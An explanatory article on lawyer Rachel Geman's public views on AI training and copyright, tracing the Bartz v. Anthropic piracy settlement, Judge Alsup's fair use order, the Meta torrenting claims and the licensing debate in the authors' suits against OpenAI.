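# Rachel Geman's public views on AI training, copyright and authors' rights

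## Rachel Geman and the lawsuits on behalf of authors

Rachel Geman is an American lawyer who represents authors and publishers in copyright suits against AI companies. She is a partner in the New York office of Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein, a plaintiffs' firm. She was co-lead counsel for the authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit over pirated books that ended in July 2026 with a $1.5 billion settlement. Her public statements on AI and copyright began in September 2023 and cover piracy as a wrong in its own right, permission and payment for training, licensing, and class actions against AI companies.

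Geman worked in other fields before copyright. Her biography from her firm, Lieff Cabraser, begins with employment and civil rights cases, including a $215 million settlement for women who worked at Goldman Sachs, a lending discrimination case for the City of Philadelphia against Wells Fargo, and a forced labour case for 200 Colombian workers. She chairs the firm's practice under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. An early whistleblower case helped recover $78.5 million from the University of Phoenix. In a November 2023 profile in Modern Counsel, excerpted by Lieff Cabraser, Geman said the firm's cases have fraud in common, along with the habit of blaming the victim for missing "a convoluted item on page forty-two" of a contract.

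Geman's technology cases grew out of consumer law. She was co-lead counsel in a privacy suit against Plaid, a financial technology company, which settled for $58 million in 2022. The authors' suits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic followed. Their subject was new to her practice, but like her earlier cases, they involved a large group of people with similar complaints against one well-funded company.

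### Copyright, training and class actions

Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves. Anyone may write a novel about a dynastic war, but only the copyright owner of *A Game of Thrones* may copy its text or license a film of it. The owner may be the author, the publisher or an heir, and book contracts often divide the rights, so publishers and literary estates appear in these cases alongside writers.

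Fair use, the main exception to copyright in US law, makes some copying lawful without permission. A court decides by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Courts readily allow a reviewer to quote a paragraph but not a rival to reprint the whole book. In cases between these, the outcome depends heavily on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it gives the copied material a new purpose or character. The factors have no fixed weights, and two judges can reach different decisions on similar facts.

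A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. To train one, a company gathers text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose one book contains the sentence "The keeper climbed the stairs and lit the lamp". Given everything before the last word, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training software then adjusts the numbers so that "lamp" would get a slightly higher probability next time. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can produce fluent prose. It does not store its books as a library does, though it can sometimes reproduce passages from them.

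In October 2025, Geman said on the litigator John Quinn's podcast, Law disrupted, that AI companies want books for their quality and may also use them to test models or decide what else to acquire. In a court brief, Microsoft (2026) gives books a smaller role, describing them as one part of the large and varied data used to build a general-purpose technology.

Training raises a copyright question because a company has to copy a book before it can train a model on it. The company downloads or scans the text, stores it, cleans it and feeds it to the training software. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that OpenAI and Microsoft call this fair use, arguing that the models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them. The opposing publishers call it unlicensed copying that yields competing products.

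Most of the authors' cases are class actions, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. A court must first certify the class, which means allowing the case to go ahead in that form, and it appoints class counsel to represent all the members. The outcome normally binds members who do nothing. Those who would rather sue alone can opt out, but they give up their share of any payment. When the court certified the class in *Bartz*, Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) advised book authors, publishers and authors' heirs to pay attention, since there was a good chance the case now included them.

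The money at stake comes from statutory damages. An author whose novel is in a training set would struggle to prove a financial loss, but US law allows the copyright owner to claim a sum for each infringed work instead, normally between $750 and $30,000, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner must have registered the copyright in time, normally before the infringement began. These amounts are modest for federal litigation when only one book is involved, but for the roughly 482,000 books in the *Bartz* settlement, the ordinary minimum comes to about $360 million and the maximum for wilful infringement to about $72 billion.

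### From the OpenAI suit to the Anthropic settlement

The Authors Guild, an organisation that represents writers, and seventeen novelists, including John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin, sued OpenAI in federal court in New York on 19 September 2023. Geman was their co-counsel. In the press release (Lieff Cabraser, 2023), she objected that OpenAI had copied books without offering authors a choice or payment. She told Ars Technica that the suit was "in no way a case against technology".

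That suit led to the one against Anthropic. In *Litigators of the Week*, a Law.com interview (Todd, 2025), Geman traced the Anthropic case to "an outpouring of interest" from other writers who wanted to hold other AI companies to account. Her co-lead counsel, Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey, said the immediate cause was a news story in mid-2024 revealing that Anthropic had used Books3, a dataset of pirated books. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the company in San Francisco on 19 August 2024.

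The newer case soon overtook the older one, largely because of the judge, William Alsup. Geman recalled on the podcast that at the first conference Alsup wanted the exchange of evidence finished by the end of August 2025 and a trial that December. In June 2025 he held that training on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no such defence for downloading millions of them from shadow libraries, which are websites that offer copyrighted books free and without permission.

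On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class and appointed the two firms to lead it. Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement* (2025) put the number of pirated copies at seven million. Lieff Cabraser explained that the class included only owners of registered books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and that Anthropic had downloaded from the shadow libraries Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror. Those conditions help explain why the settlement covers hundreds of thousands of books rather than millions.

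The parties met with a mediator, the former federal judge Layn Phillips, on 19 August 2025 but failed to agree. They kept talking and about a week later had a term sheet, a short document setting out the main points of a deal. Nelson dated it to late at night on 25 August; his colleague Rohit Nath said it was signed on the 26th. The full agreement went to the court on 5 September, and that month Geman and Nelson also submitted a joint statement, the *Class Counsel Declaration* (2025). Alsup was sceptical at first and sent the lawyers 34 questions, then gave preliminary approval on 25 September. He has since retired, and his successor on the case, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, granted final approval on 20 July 2026.

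Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for just over 482,000 books, or about $3,100 each before deductions. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books by final approval, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Geman said on the podcast that Anthropic would also destroy the pirated files and was certifying that it had not trained its commercial models on them. In return, class members give up their claims over those books, but only for conduct up to late August 2025. Nath pointed out that copyright owners of books Anthropic had bought and scanned, but not pirated, gave up nothing.

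In Lieff Cabraser's *Historic Anthropic Copyright Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), Geman ended her comment on the approval with the words "This is just the start". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, instead pointed to the earlier fair use decision as a landmark. The settlement left that decision in place, but it is one trial judge's view, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

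The first suit is still open. In April 2025 a judicial panel joined it with similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, and both sides have asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. They finished their written arguments in November 2026, and Stein has not scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). By October 2025 Geman's firm was also pursuing cases against Nvidia, Databricks and Meta.

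### The record of Geman's views

The publications listed in Geman's biography deal with employment law, whistleblowers and class actions. Her views on AI and copyright appear instead in press statements, court papers and two long interviews.

| Date | Item | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Statement on the OpenAI suit (Lieff Cabraser) and a remark to Ars Technica | Geman, as counsel for the authors |
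| 2025 | Motion for class certification in *Bartz*, quoted by Daily Journal | The plaintiffs' legal team |
| September 2025 | *Class Counsel Declaration* | Geman and Nelson jointly |
| 6 October 2025 | Law.com interview by Todd | Geman, Nelson and Nath, answering separately |
| 28 October 2025 | Law disrupted podcast | Geman, Nelson and Nath in conversation |
| July 2026 | Statement on final approval (Lieff Cabraser) | Geman, as class counsel |

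The motion needs the most careful reading, because lawyers write motions as a team to win a point for a client. Daily Journal reports that Geman argued in it that this was "an open and shut case", and lists twelve other lawyers for the plaintiffs. The motion is fair evidence that Geman was willing to argue this position in court, but weak evidence of how she would phrase it herself or how sure she is.

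Geman's press statements are hers alone, but she makes them as an advocate too, and her firm publishes them on a website with a notice that the site may count as advertising. Her clients also issue their own statements. Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, for example, wrote the September 2025 line about "real accountability for Anthropic", which Reuters reported and drwebdomain.blog's *Media Roundup & Statements* (2025) reproduced.

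Geman comes closest to speaking unguardedly in the two interviews, but in both it is easy to mistake a colleague's point for hers. In the Law.com piece she gives five answers, one of which is a list of colleagues. In the others she discusses where the case came from, the plan for paying the class, the other lawsuits and, at the end, the place of books in thought and language. Nath explains how piracy became a separate claim, and Nelson defends the figure of $3,000 a book. On the podcast, Nelson says outright that training itself violates copyright, and Geman, speaking straight after him, turns to consent. At another point she says she agrees with everything Nelson has just said about the payment and the message it sends, so it is reasonable to attribute those views to both of them.

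The podcast transcript also contains many errors, as a note above it warns is possible. "Judge Alsup" becomes "Judge also", and Nath's point about wilful infringement comes out as "wolf". Most of the errors are harmless, but one falls in the middle of Geman's argument about authors, where the transcript has "the creators who are so instrumental in it should be created". She may have said "credited", "compensated" or "protected". Those are different demands, so the sentence alone is weak evidence of her position.

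Geman made all of these statements while she had a case pending or a settlement to defend. When she recorded the podcast, the *Bartz* settlement still needed final approval and the OpenAI suit was under way, so she had good reason to praise the settlement and to concede nothing that might hurt the suit. This doesn't make her views insincere, but readers can infer very little from her silence on a weak point.

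Geman has also spoken at conferences, but there is less record of what she said there. She sat on a panel about AI and civil litigation at the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, on 12 April 2024. The organisers' page, BCLT & CJRI's *AI and Evidence in Civil Litigation* (2024), offered the session only until 1 January 2026. Law360's report, *'Much More Is Coming'* (2024), covered the three morning panels, and hers was the fourth. The biography also lists an American Bar Association panel on AI litigation in October 2025, but gives only its title. The firm published advance notices for two more recent events, a symposium at the University of Pennsylvania on 27 October 2026 and a conference at Yale on 13 November. Lieff Cabraser's *Rachel Geman to Speak at Penn Plaintiffs' Law Association Annual Symposium* (2026) announced a discussion of *Bartz* and the future of litigation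 against large technology companies. Lieff Cabraser's *Rachel Geman and Annika K. Martin to Discuss AI Accountability at Yale* (2026) mentioned the firm's cases over deepfakes, a newer line of work.

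## Why Geman treats piracy as a separate wrong from training

On the Law disrupted podcast, John Quinn asked Geman what AI companies do with pirated books besides training on them. She first said that reproducing protected works from pirate sites is "irredeemably infringing" and that acquiring books that way is wrong "per se". She added that the uses of the books raise "other problems as well". On this view, a company that downloads a novel from a shadow library has already infringed the copyright, whatever it does with the file, even if training on it turns out to be lawful. Training a model on the novel may be a second infringement.

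Geman presented this as "our view", meaning the legal team's. She gave a broader reason in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025): "Piracy harms those who devote their lives to writing and publishing books". She added that companies that exploit piracy and endanger the creative industries must be accountable. The press statement is about damage to a profession, which is hard to measure, while the podcast remark is about a breach of the law, for which an owner can claim statutory damages.

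Rohit Nath, who took the lead for the authors on fair use, gives the fullest account of how the team turned this into a legal claim. He told Todd that the key was to frame the piracy as a separate violation of the Copyright Act, which Anthropic committed the moment it copied the files. In court he compared the company to teenagers in the early 2000s who got music and films free from file-sharing networks. On the podcast, Justin Nelson called this the "Napster theory", after the best known of those networks. He said he had described it to Judge Alsup at the first conference, alongside the claim that training is not fair use. Because they had made two claims, the authors still had a case after they lost on training.

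Geman and Nelson signed Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), which credits class counsel with developing the theory. According to the motion, no court had previously recognised such a claim against an AI company on an evidentiary record.

### Alsup's order of June 2025

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) sets out the facts. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded the 196,640 books of Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million copies from LibGen that June. The company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. Starting in 2024, it bought millions of print books, often second-hand, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the pirated and scanned files in a central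 library, which it planned to store "forever", and its engineers copied selections from the library to train particular models.

Anthropic argued that all this copying had one use, training. The authors said there were at least two, since building a library was a use in itself. Alsup agreed with the authors. He relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the singer Prince, under which a court must examine each use separately and look at what the user did with the work, whatever the user intended. He therefore applied the four factors to each kind of copy, with these results:

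| Factor | Copies made for training | Bought books, scanned | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | For fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Outcome | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

The second factor had the same result each time because it concerned the same books, which were published works with plenty of creative expression. The results on the other factors depended on what Anthropic did with each copy.

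Alsup found training "spectacularly" transformative because the models used the books to learn how to produce new text. He found scanning transformative for the narrower reason that Anthropic had replaced a paper copy it had paid for with a searchable file that took up less space. Anthropic did not keep the paper copy or share the file outside the company. The pirated files merely took the place of copies that Anthropic could have bought.

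Anthropic copied whole books in every case, so the third factor depended on whether each purpose justified copying that much. Training a model takes billions of words, and a scan is of little use unless it is complete. But Anthropic had no right to hold the pirated books at all, and Alsup thought almost any copying would have been too much for a library of books that might prove useful one day. On market harm, he noted that the authors did not allege that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. The pirated files, however, displaced sales "copy for copy".

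Anthropic had asked for judgment without a trial, and Alsup granted it on training and scanning but refused it on the pirated library. The authors had not asked for judgment in their own favour. Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages, but the parties settled before it took place, so no jury found Anthropic liable.

Geman's phrase "irredeemably infringing" also comes from this order. Alsup doubted that any company could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately used the copy for training and then discarded it. But he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule, and he relied on the narrower ground that Anthropic had kept its copies to build a permanent library. Geman treats the broad rule as settled, so in her view a company does wrong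 even if it deletes a pirated book after training on it. Alsup strongly hinted that he would agree, but he left the question open.

### Five cases

The distinction matters for Andrea Bartz's novels. Anthropic had pirated copies of two, *The Herd* and *The Lost Night*. It later bought and scanned those two, along with *We Were Never Here* and *The Spare Room*.

*The Spare Room* is an example of a book that was bought and scanned. Under Alsup's order, the scan was fair use, and so was any training on it. Geman has no recorded statement on scanning. The authors' legal team argued that the change of format infringed copyright, and her remark about "other problems" suggests that she objects to training on the scan too. But the piracy theory does not protect this book. Anthropic needed no permission to buy a used copy, and Bartz would earn nothing from the sale. Other companies may also buy and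 scan books. *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (Entangled Text, 2026), from a writing-software company's news page, describes filings in which authors say that Meta's internal slides cited the Anthropic ruling as the reason for a programme to do this.

For pirated books used in training, Alsup ruled that the download was not fair use but that the further copy engineers made for training was. Geman objects to both. In the 2026 motion, she and Nelson described the training ruling as covering "purchased and scanned books". Alsup's ruling was broader than that. He found that Anthropic had trained models on portions of LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, and he approved the training copies without distinguishing them by source.

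The easiest case for Geman is a pirated book that was stored and never used for training. Alsup's reasoning also fits this case best. Anthropic kept books even after deciding never to train on them, so it could not defend those copies as a step in training. Geman's objection to the acquisition applies in full. Without the piracy theory, the copyright owner of such a book would have had no claim.

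Anthropic bought *The Herd* after pirating it. Alsup held that a later purchase does not absolve a company of the earlier theft, though it may affect the amount of statutory damages. Geman has not discussed this situation on the record, but if the acquisition is wrong in itself, paying afterwards can't make it right. The effect on damages could still have been large. Nelson recalled on the podcast that Alsup had raised the possibility of basing damages on the price of a used book, which would have pushed any award towards the $750 minimum.

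Alsup did not rule on whether passing a torrented book on to others is a further infringement. The authors had based their claims against Anthropic on its own copying. The question is now at issue in a suit against Meta. Geman has said that torrenting can spread books to other people and has criticised AI companies for it.

### Kadrey v. Meta and the older technology cases

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, took a different view of downloading in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Meta had also taken books from shadow libraries. Chhabria judged the downloads by their later purpose, which was to train Meta's Llama models. Because he considered that purpose highly transformative, the pirated source did not defeat Meta's defence.

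In a *Scaling Laws* discussion comparing the two rulings (Rozenshtein and Samuelson, 2025), Berkeley copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson called it an exaggeration to say that pirated sources necessarily taint the use. She said the people who downloaded the books wanted to extract knowledge from them, not to sell them in competition with the authors.

The two judges differ over whether a download is a step in training or a separate act. For example, a critic might download a pirated novel to review it. The download may be lawful if it shares the review's purpose, but if it is a separate act, the critic still owes the price of a copy, however original the review. Alsup preferred to treat the download as a separate act because otherwise anyone with a transformative project in mind could take any book for free. He quoted Anthropic's lawyer, who had conceded that letting researchers take whatever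 textbooks they wanted would "destroy the academic publishing market".

This reply is strong for books on sale but weaker for a book that nobody can buy or borrow, and Alsup limited his remarks to "otherwise available copies". Geman makes no exception for unavailable books when she says that copying from pirate sites is "a hundred percent" wrong. She has not answered Chhabria's reasoning on the record. Nath, not Geman, brought up the Meta decision on the podcast, as an example of the risks that made settling with Anthropic attractive.

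Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* quotes Chhabria as writing that his decision did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. The authors had lost because their evidence of harm was inadequate. They wanted to appeal immediately, but in July 2026 Chhabria made them wait so that the issue could be appealed with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. For now, neither judge has to follow the other's approach.

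Quinn, whose firm represents AI companies, objected that when a new technology uses existing works, courts have tended to put "a thumb on the scales" and find fair use, with Napster as an exception. Geman conceded that technology companies won many early internet cases, but she said those decisions depended on their particular facts and were not "God speaking to Moses". She added that other precedents protect copyright holders in somewhat similar situations, though she named none.

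Alsup's order supports her on piracy. He noted that Google, in the Google Books litigation, had started from books that libraries already held lawfully, and that Accolade, in *Sega v. Accolade*, had bought the video game cartridges it copied to learn how to make compatible games. He also cited two decisions against copiers: *Napster* and a ruling against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had copied journal articles for their personal files, even though the company had paid for the originals. On training, however, Alsup relied on the technology cases and ruled for Anthropic, much as Quinn's account would predict.

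### Torrenting and the claim against Meta

In the Law.com interview with Todd, Geman said that torrented books "can be copied and reproduced to others as well". She said this is one of the ways certain AI companies have "reinvigorated book piracy".

Her charge follows from the way BitTorrent, which Meta used, shares files. The system splits a file into pieces, and while a user is downloading it, the software normally sends the pieces they already have to other users. Continuing to share after the download finishes is called "seeding". US law gives copyright owners separate exclusive rights to reproduce and distribute a work, so a company that torrents a book may infringe both.

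Geman said her firm was pursuing claims against Meta over this, and her description matches the part of *Kadrey* that Chhabria has yet to decide. Meta's defence extends his reasoning about downloads to uploads. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta calls any uploading "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. Meta argues that BitTorrent was the more reliable way to get the datasets, that the shadow library Anna's Archive offered no other way to download in bulk, and that sharing is inherent in the system. Publishers in related suits reply that sharing may have been a setting Meta chose not to change. A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding, but it apparently did not prevent the sharing that happens during a download.

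Meta has since admitted in another suit that it torrented portions of LibGen, and said that some data was uploaded, according to PayAuthors' *Meta's answer in Hobbs v. Meta admits downloading LibGen by direct download* (2026). PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to identify everyone who approved the torrenting or decided whether to seed.

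The authors have also added a claim that Meta helped other users infringe. MLex reports that Chhabria allowed the claim on the same day the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. The authors' main brief is due on 11 December 2026, Meta's is due a month later, and a hearing is set for 25 February 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*.

Meta's admission supports Geman's account of the mechanism. "Reinvigorated" is a larger claim, because it implies that book piracy has grown or revived as a result. Geman gave no figures for that, and the shadow libraries already had millions of books before AI companies began using them. Testing her claim would require knowing how much Meta uploaded and whether the recipients could easily have got the same files elsewhere.

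### Destroying the files

Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them. Geman called the destruction "more than just a cleanup" on the podcast. She said class members feel "upset and shocked and almost exposed" when they find their books on the lists. She compared the experience to learning that a private email has got out, but many times worse.

The comparison is a little odd, since the books were already on public sale. The authors had lost control over who held copies and on what terms, and payment alone would not restore that. Destroying the files also addresses the conduct that decided the case against Anthropic, which was its plan to keep everything permanently. If the company had paid and kept the files, the settlement would have resembled a late purchase of the library.

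The remedy does not cover Books3. It applies to the downloaded files and their copies, and does not state that Anthropic must delete or retrain a model. The 2026 motion gives Anthropic 30 days from final judgment to destroy the files, or until any duty to preserve them as evidence ends. Approval of the settlement in July 2026 therefore did not mean that the files would be gone by August.

### What Anthropic certified

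Geman said Anthropic was certifying that it had not used "these works" to train its commercial models, which seems to conflict with press reports. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News had a headline about "pirated books used to train the Claude chatbot". Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) presented the use of pirated books for training only as the authors' accusation.

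In the agreement, as quoted in the 2026 motion, Anthropic "represents" that no portion of the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror datasets was in the training data of any of its commercially released language models. Geman's summary is close to this, but "these works" is too broad, because *The Lost Night* was also in Books3 and Anthropic bought and scanned a copy. Claude could have learned from the novel by either route without making the certification false.

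The certification is also compatible with Alsup's finding that Anthropic trained models on portions of both datasets, provided that Anthropic never released those models commercially. Alsup did not match datasets to versions of Claude. He complained that Anthropic had resisted disclosing what it trained on and had taken back a spreadsheet showing the mix of data in various models. The authors' lawyers had an agreed procedure for inspecting training data and source code, so they could check the certification to some extent, but no court has tested it at trial.

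## Permission, payment and licensing for AI training

Geman first spoke publicly about AI in September 2023, in Lieff Cabraser's announcement of the OpenAI suit. She said the company had copied authors' works "without offering any choices or any compensation". She said this "threatens the role and livelihood of writers as a whole", and that without the books the defendants would have "a vastly different commercial product". She did not mention piracy, and her objections would apply equally to a book that a company bought and scanned.

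The Authors Guild's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which lists Geman first among the authors' lawyers, went further and said that OpenAI would have "no commercial product" without the books. The plaintiffs have since moved away from that claim, and in the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) they argue that OpenAI and Microsoft admit they could have built a working model without the plaintiffs' books. Geman's milder version holds up better. The complaint quotes OpenAI's 2019 comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office, which said that leaving out copyrighted works would cause "significant reductions in model quality".

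OpenAI (2026) replies in its own motion that any one work is "an infinitesimally small part of the whole". Both claims can be true, because Geman was talking about the books of the whole proposed class. Removing one novel from the training data would probably make no measurable difference, but removing every copyrighted book might make the model write noticeably worse.

### Choice and payment

The announcement said the authors wanted damages and an injunction "in the form of a fair licensing regime". An injunction usually orders a defendant to stop doing something, but a licensing regime would let OpenAI keep using the books on agreed or court-approved terms. The announcement did not propose a rate or say whether an author could refuse. The complaint asked for a permanent injunction and for damages for the lost chance to license the books and the harm to their market.

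Geman objected to the lack of both choice and payment, and a compulsory fee would address only the payment. If the regime set a standard fee and made every book available, a novelist who did not want her books in any model at any price would be paid but could not refuse. If it covered only authors who signed up, she could stay out, and OpenAI could not use her books. On the Law disrupted podcast two years later, Geman stressed choice, saying the lack of consent was "really in their craw", meaning her clients and other rights holders.

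Scott Sholder of Cowan, DeBaets, Abrahams & Sheppard, Geman's co-counsel in the OpenAI suit, said the authors did not object to generative AI as such. He said OpenAI could have trained on works in the public domain, free for anyone to copy, or "paid a reasonable licensing fee". Geman has made the same argument in court through the complaint, in nearly the same words. Her colleague Justin Nelson said flatly on the podcast that "the training itself really is a copyright violation".

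### Geman's argument for consent

Geman's fullest argument for consent, also from the podcast, has four steps:

1. AI is either an ordinary technology or a grave danger. Some prominent scientists say language models "have already peaked", while others see a 15 to 20% chance of catastrophe.
2. If AI is ordinary, the people whose work went into it deserve protection.
3. If AI is dangerous, their permission matters even more.
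4. Creators should therefore have protection either way.

The "already peaked" view in the first step has held up badly, since in September 2026 OpenAI could cite breakthroughs in reasoning models and agents that came after the models in the lawsuit. The second step contains the garbled phrase "should be created", so the word "protection" comes from the previous sentence, where Geman says "you gotta protect the content creators" under either scenario.

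Geman called this "almost like" Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Pascal had to weigh that reward against a finite loss, but Geman doesn't need to consider odds or stakes because her conclusion is the same whichever scientists are right.

The two cases do not cover everything, since AI could turn out to be extraordinary and mostly beneficial. The third step is also weaker than it looks. If AI might kill people, everyone has an interest in how companies build it, including people who have never published anything. Licensing a novel would not make the model safer, so the danger is a better argument for public regulation than for a right that belongs only to copyright owners. Unlike people who have never published, however, authors can object that a company has made them contribute to something they fear or oppose. The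 complaint in the OpenAI suit comes close to this objection when it calls the authors "unwilling accomplices in their own replacement".

The second step needs a reason why contributing to a technology earns protection. Geman comes closest to giving one when she speaks of the role of books in thought as well as language, as she did at the end of the Law.com interview in October 2025 and again when the court approved the *Bartz* settlement in July 2026. On this view, authors deserve protection because they supply some of the thinking in a model as well as good sentences.

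The thought in books is a good reason to value authors, but relying on it could be awkward in court, because copyright does not cover ideas. OpenAI argues that it copied books to learn general patterns, facts and concepts that nobody owns, and this argument tends to be stronger if books are valuable to a model mainly for their ideas. The authors' 2026 brief accordingly emphasises word choice, syntax, turns of phrase and characters.

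The whole argument supports a moral duty more than a legal one. The author's consent is not one of the four fair use factors, and OpenAI quotes the Supreme Court's statement that if a use is fair, "no permission need be sought or granted". To establish a legal duty, Geman also needs the premise that training infringes copyright. Nelson had just asserted this, and Geman had argued it in the 2023 complaint, but the four steps don't prove it.

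### Is permission "not our hardest problem"?

Geman called getting permission "eminently doable". She reasoned that a world that can build such complicated models could also work out how to ask copyright holders. "This is not our hardest problem," she said. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because engineers can build a better model without outsiders' agreement, while a licence requires finding the copyright holder and agreeing on a price.

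A crime novel from 1978 might be long out of print, with an author who has died, a publisher that has changed owners twice, and a contract that doesn't mention computers. The right to license the book for training may belong to the company that now owns the publisher's backlist, or to the author's nieces. Someone has to read the contract to find out, and it may be lost.

Even when the owner is easy to find, the cost of arranging a licence may exceed the book's value for training. OpenAI says its models train on hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of tokens, and that the cost of arranging licences would "vastly exceed" what the works add, even for groups of works. *A Game of Thrones*, a long novel, has 305,507 words, or about one part in three million of a trillion-word training set. If a company paid $1 billion for the whole set at a flat rate per word, the novel would earn about $306,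 which a few hours of a lawyer's time would use up. A good novel is presumably worth more per word than an average web page, but it would have to be worth far more before negotiating over single books made sense.

Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, goes further and calls licensing content "at internet scale" impossible. Sag, a law professor, filed the brief as an outsider advising the court and backed neither side. His point is strongest for the open web, where a training set may include millions of anonymous forum posts. Geman was talking about books, which usually have a named author, a publisher and a catalogue number. In the *Bartz* settlement, owners came forward for about 91% of the books, though the class included only registered books with a catalogue number.

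Geman's position also doesn't require a company to license everything. If the company cannot find the people who hold the rights to a book, it can leave the book out. A consent rule would then make the model somewhat worse, and the dispute is over whether AI companies should accept that or authors should have no say in how their work is used.

AI companies already license content on a considerable scale. The 2026 Authors Guild brief counts more than 120 publicly disclosed licences between content providers and AI companies. OpenAI and Microsoft have both signed licences. Bulk licences are now available from several platforms, including the Copyright Clearance Center, which has sold photocopying licences for decades. They largely avoid the problem of the $306 novel, because one negotiation can cover thousands of books. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the court that robust markets for training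 licences exist. Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation argued that such licences are workable, in a brief that Hendrix says took no side. The actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh joined that brief.

The value of a licence for one book is harder to determine. The authors put total payments for books at well over $1 billion, but that includes compensation for past use, and the *Bartz* settlement alone came to $1.5 billion. They also say that buyers will pay "top dollar", but the public copy of their brief redacts the figures. The roughly $3,100 per book in *Bartz* is a poor guide, because Anthropic paid it to settle piracy claims that carried the threat of statutory damages. Sag adds in his brief that companies buy some licences to get access to material or avoid a lawsuit, so those licences don't show that a general market for training rights exists.

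Companies may also have a legal reason not to buy licences. In a complaint filed in May 2026, publishers alleged that Meta dropped licensing to protect its fair use defence. If they are right, Meta did so because of its legal strategy, not because copyright owners were hard to find, which would support Geman's view. Meta says its training on books was fair use, and if that is correct, it needed no licence.

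A company might worry because courts in New York count lost licence fees as harm under the fourth fair use factor if the market is "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In *Texaco* (1994), the appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Sidney Stein found such harm because the Copyright Clearance Center already sold licences for the photocopying at issue. In 2006 the same court refused to count lost fees for Grateful Dead concert posters that a publisher had reproduced in a book about the band. That use was transformative, and copyright owners cannot claim a market for transformative uses simply by offering to license them.

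OpenAI relies on the later case and calls the authors' argument circular, because every fair use deprives the owner of a fee they could have charged. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the licensing argument on similar grounds. So the 120 licences are good evidence for Geman's practical claim, but they will not help the authors much in court unless Stein first decides that training is not transformative.

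### The authors' motion against OpenAI and Microsoft

That question is now before Stein. On 4 September 2026 the authors asked for partial summary judgment, a ruling on some of their claims without a trial. OpenAI filed its own motion the same day. Nelson signed the authors' brief as interim lead counsel, and Geman's name does not appear on it. The arguments are the plaintiffs' team's, so it would be wrong to quote them as Geman's own.

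The motion covers 194 books and seven models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. The authors want Stein to rule that OpenAI's downloads from LibGen, its training on the books and the alleged sharing of copies were not fair use, and that Microsoft is liable for OpenAI's infringement. OpenAI answers that it downloaded books only to train on them, so the downloads served the same lawful purpose as the training. It says it used LibGen only for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

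The brief also offers some evidence for Geman's remark that AI companies "reinvigorated" book piracy. It quotes shadow libraries as saying they "were dying" until AI companies asked for their data. The libraries had their own reasons to say this, but it is at least direct testimony.

The authors have to explain why Stein should not simply follow Alsup and Chhabria, who both found training highly transformative. They say neither judge saw evidence that a company had built its model to compete with authors. Chhabria wrote in a footnote that such a purpose would count against fair use. The authors point to Tarun Gogineni, who ran OpenAI's work on writing quality and called the displacement of authors "acceptable economic disruption". He also tweeted that his "research mission" was for GPT to write the two missing books in George R.R. Martin's series.

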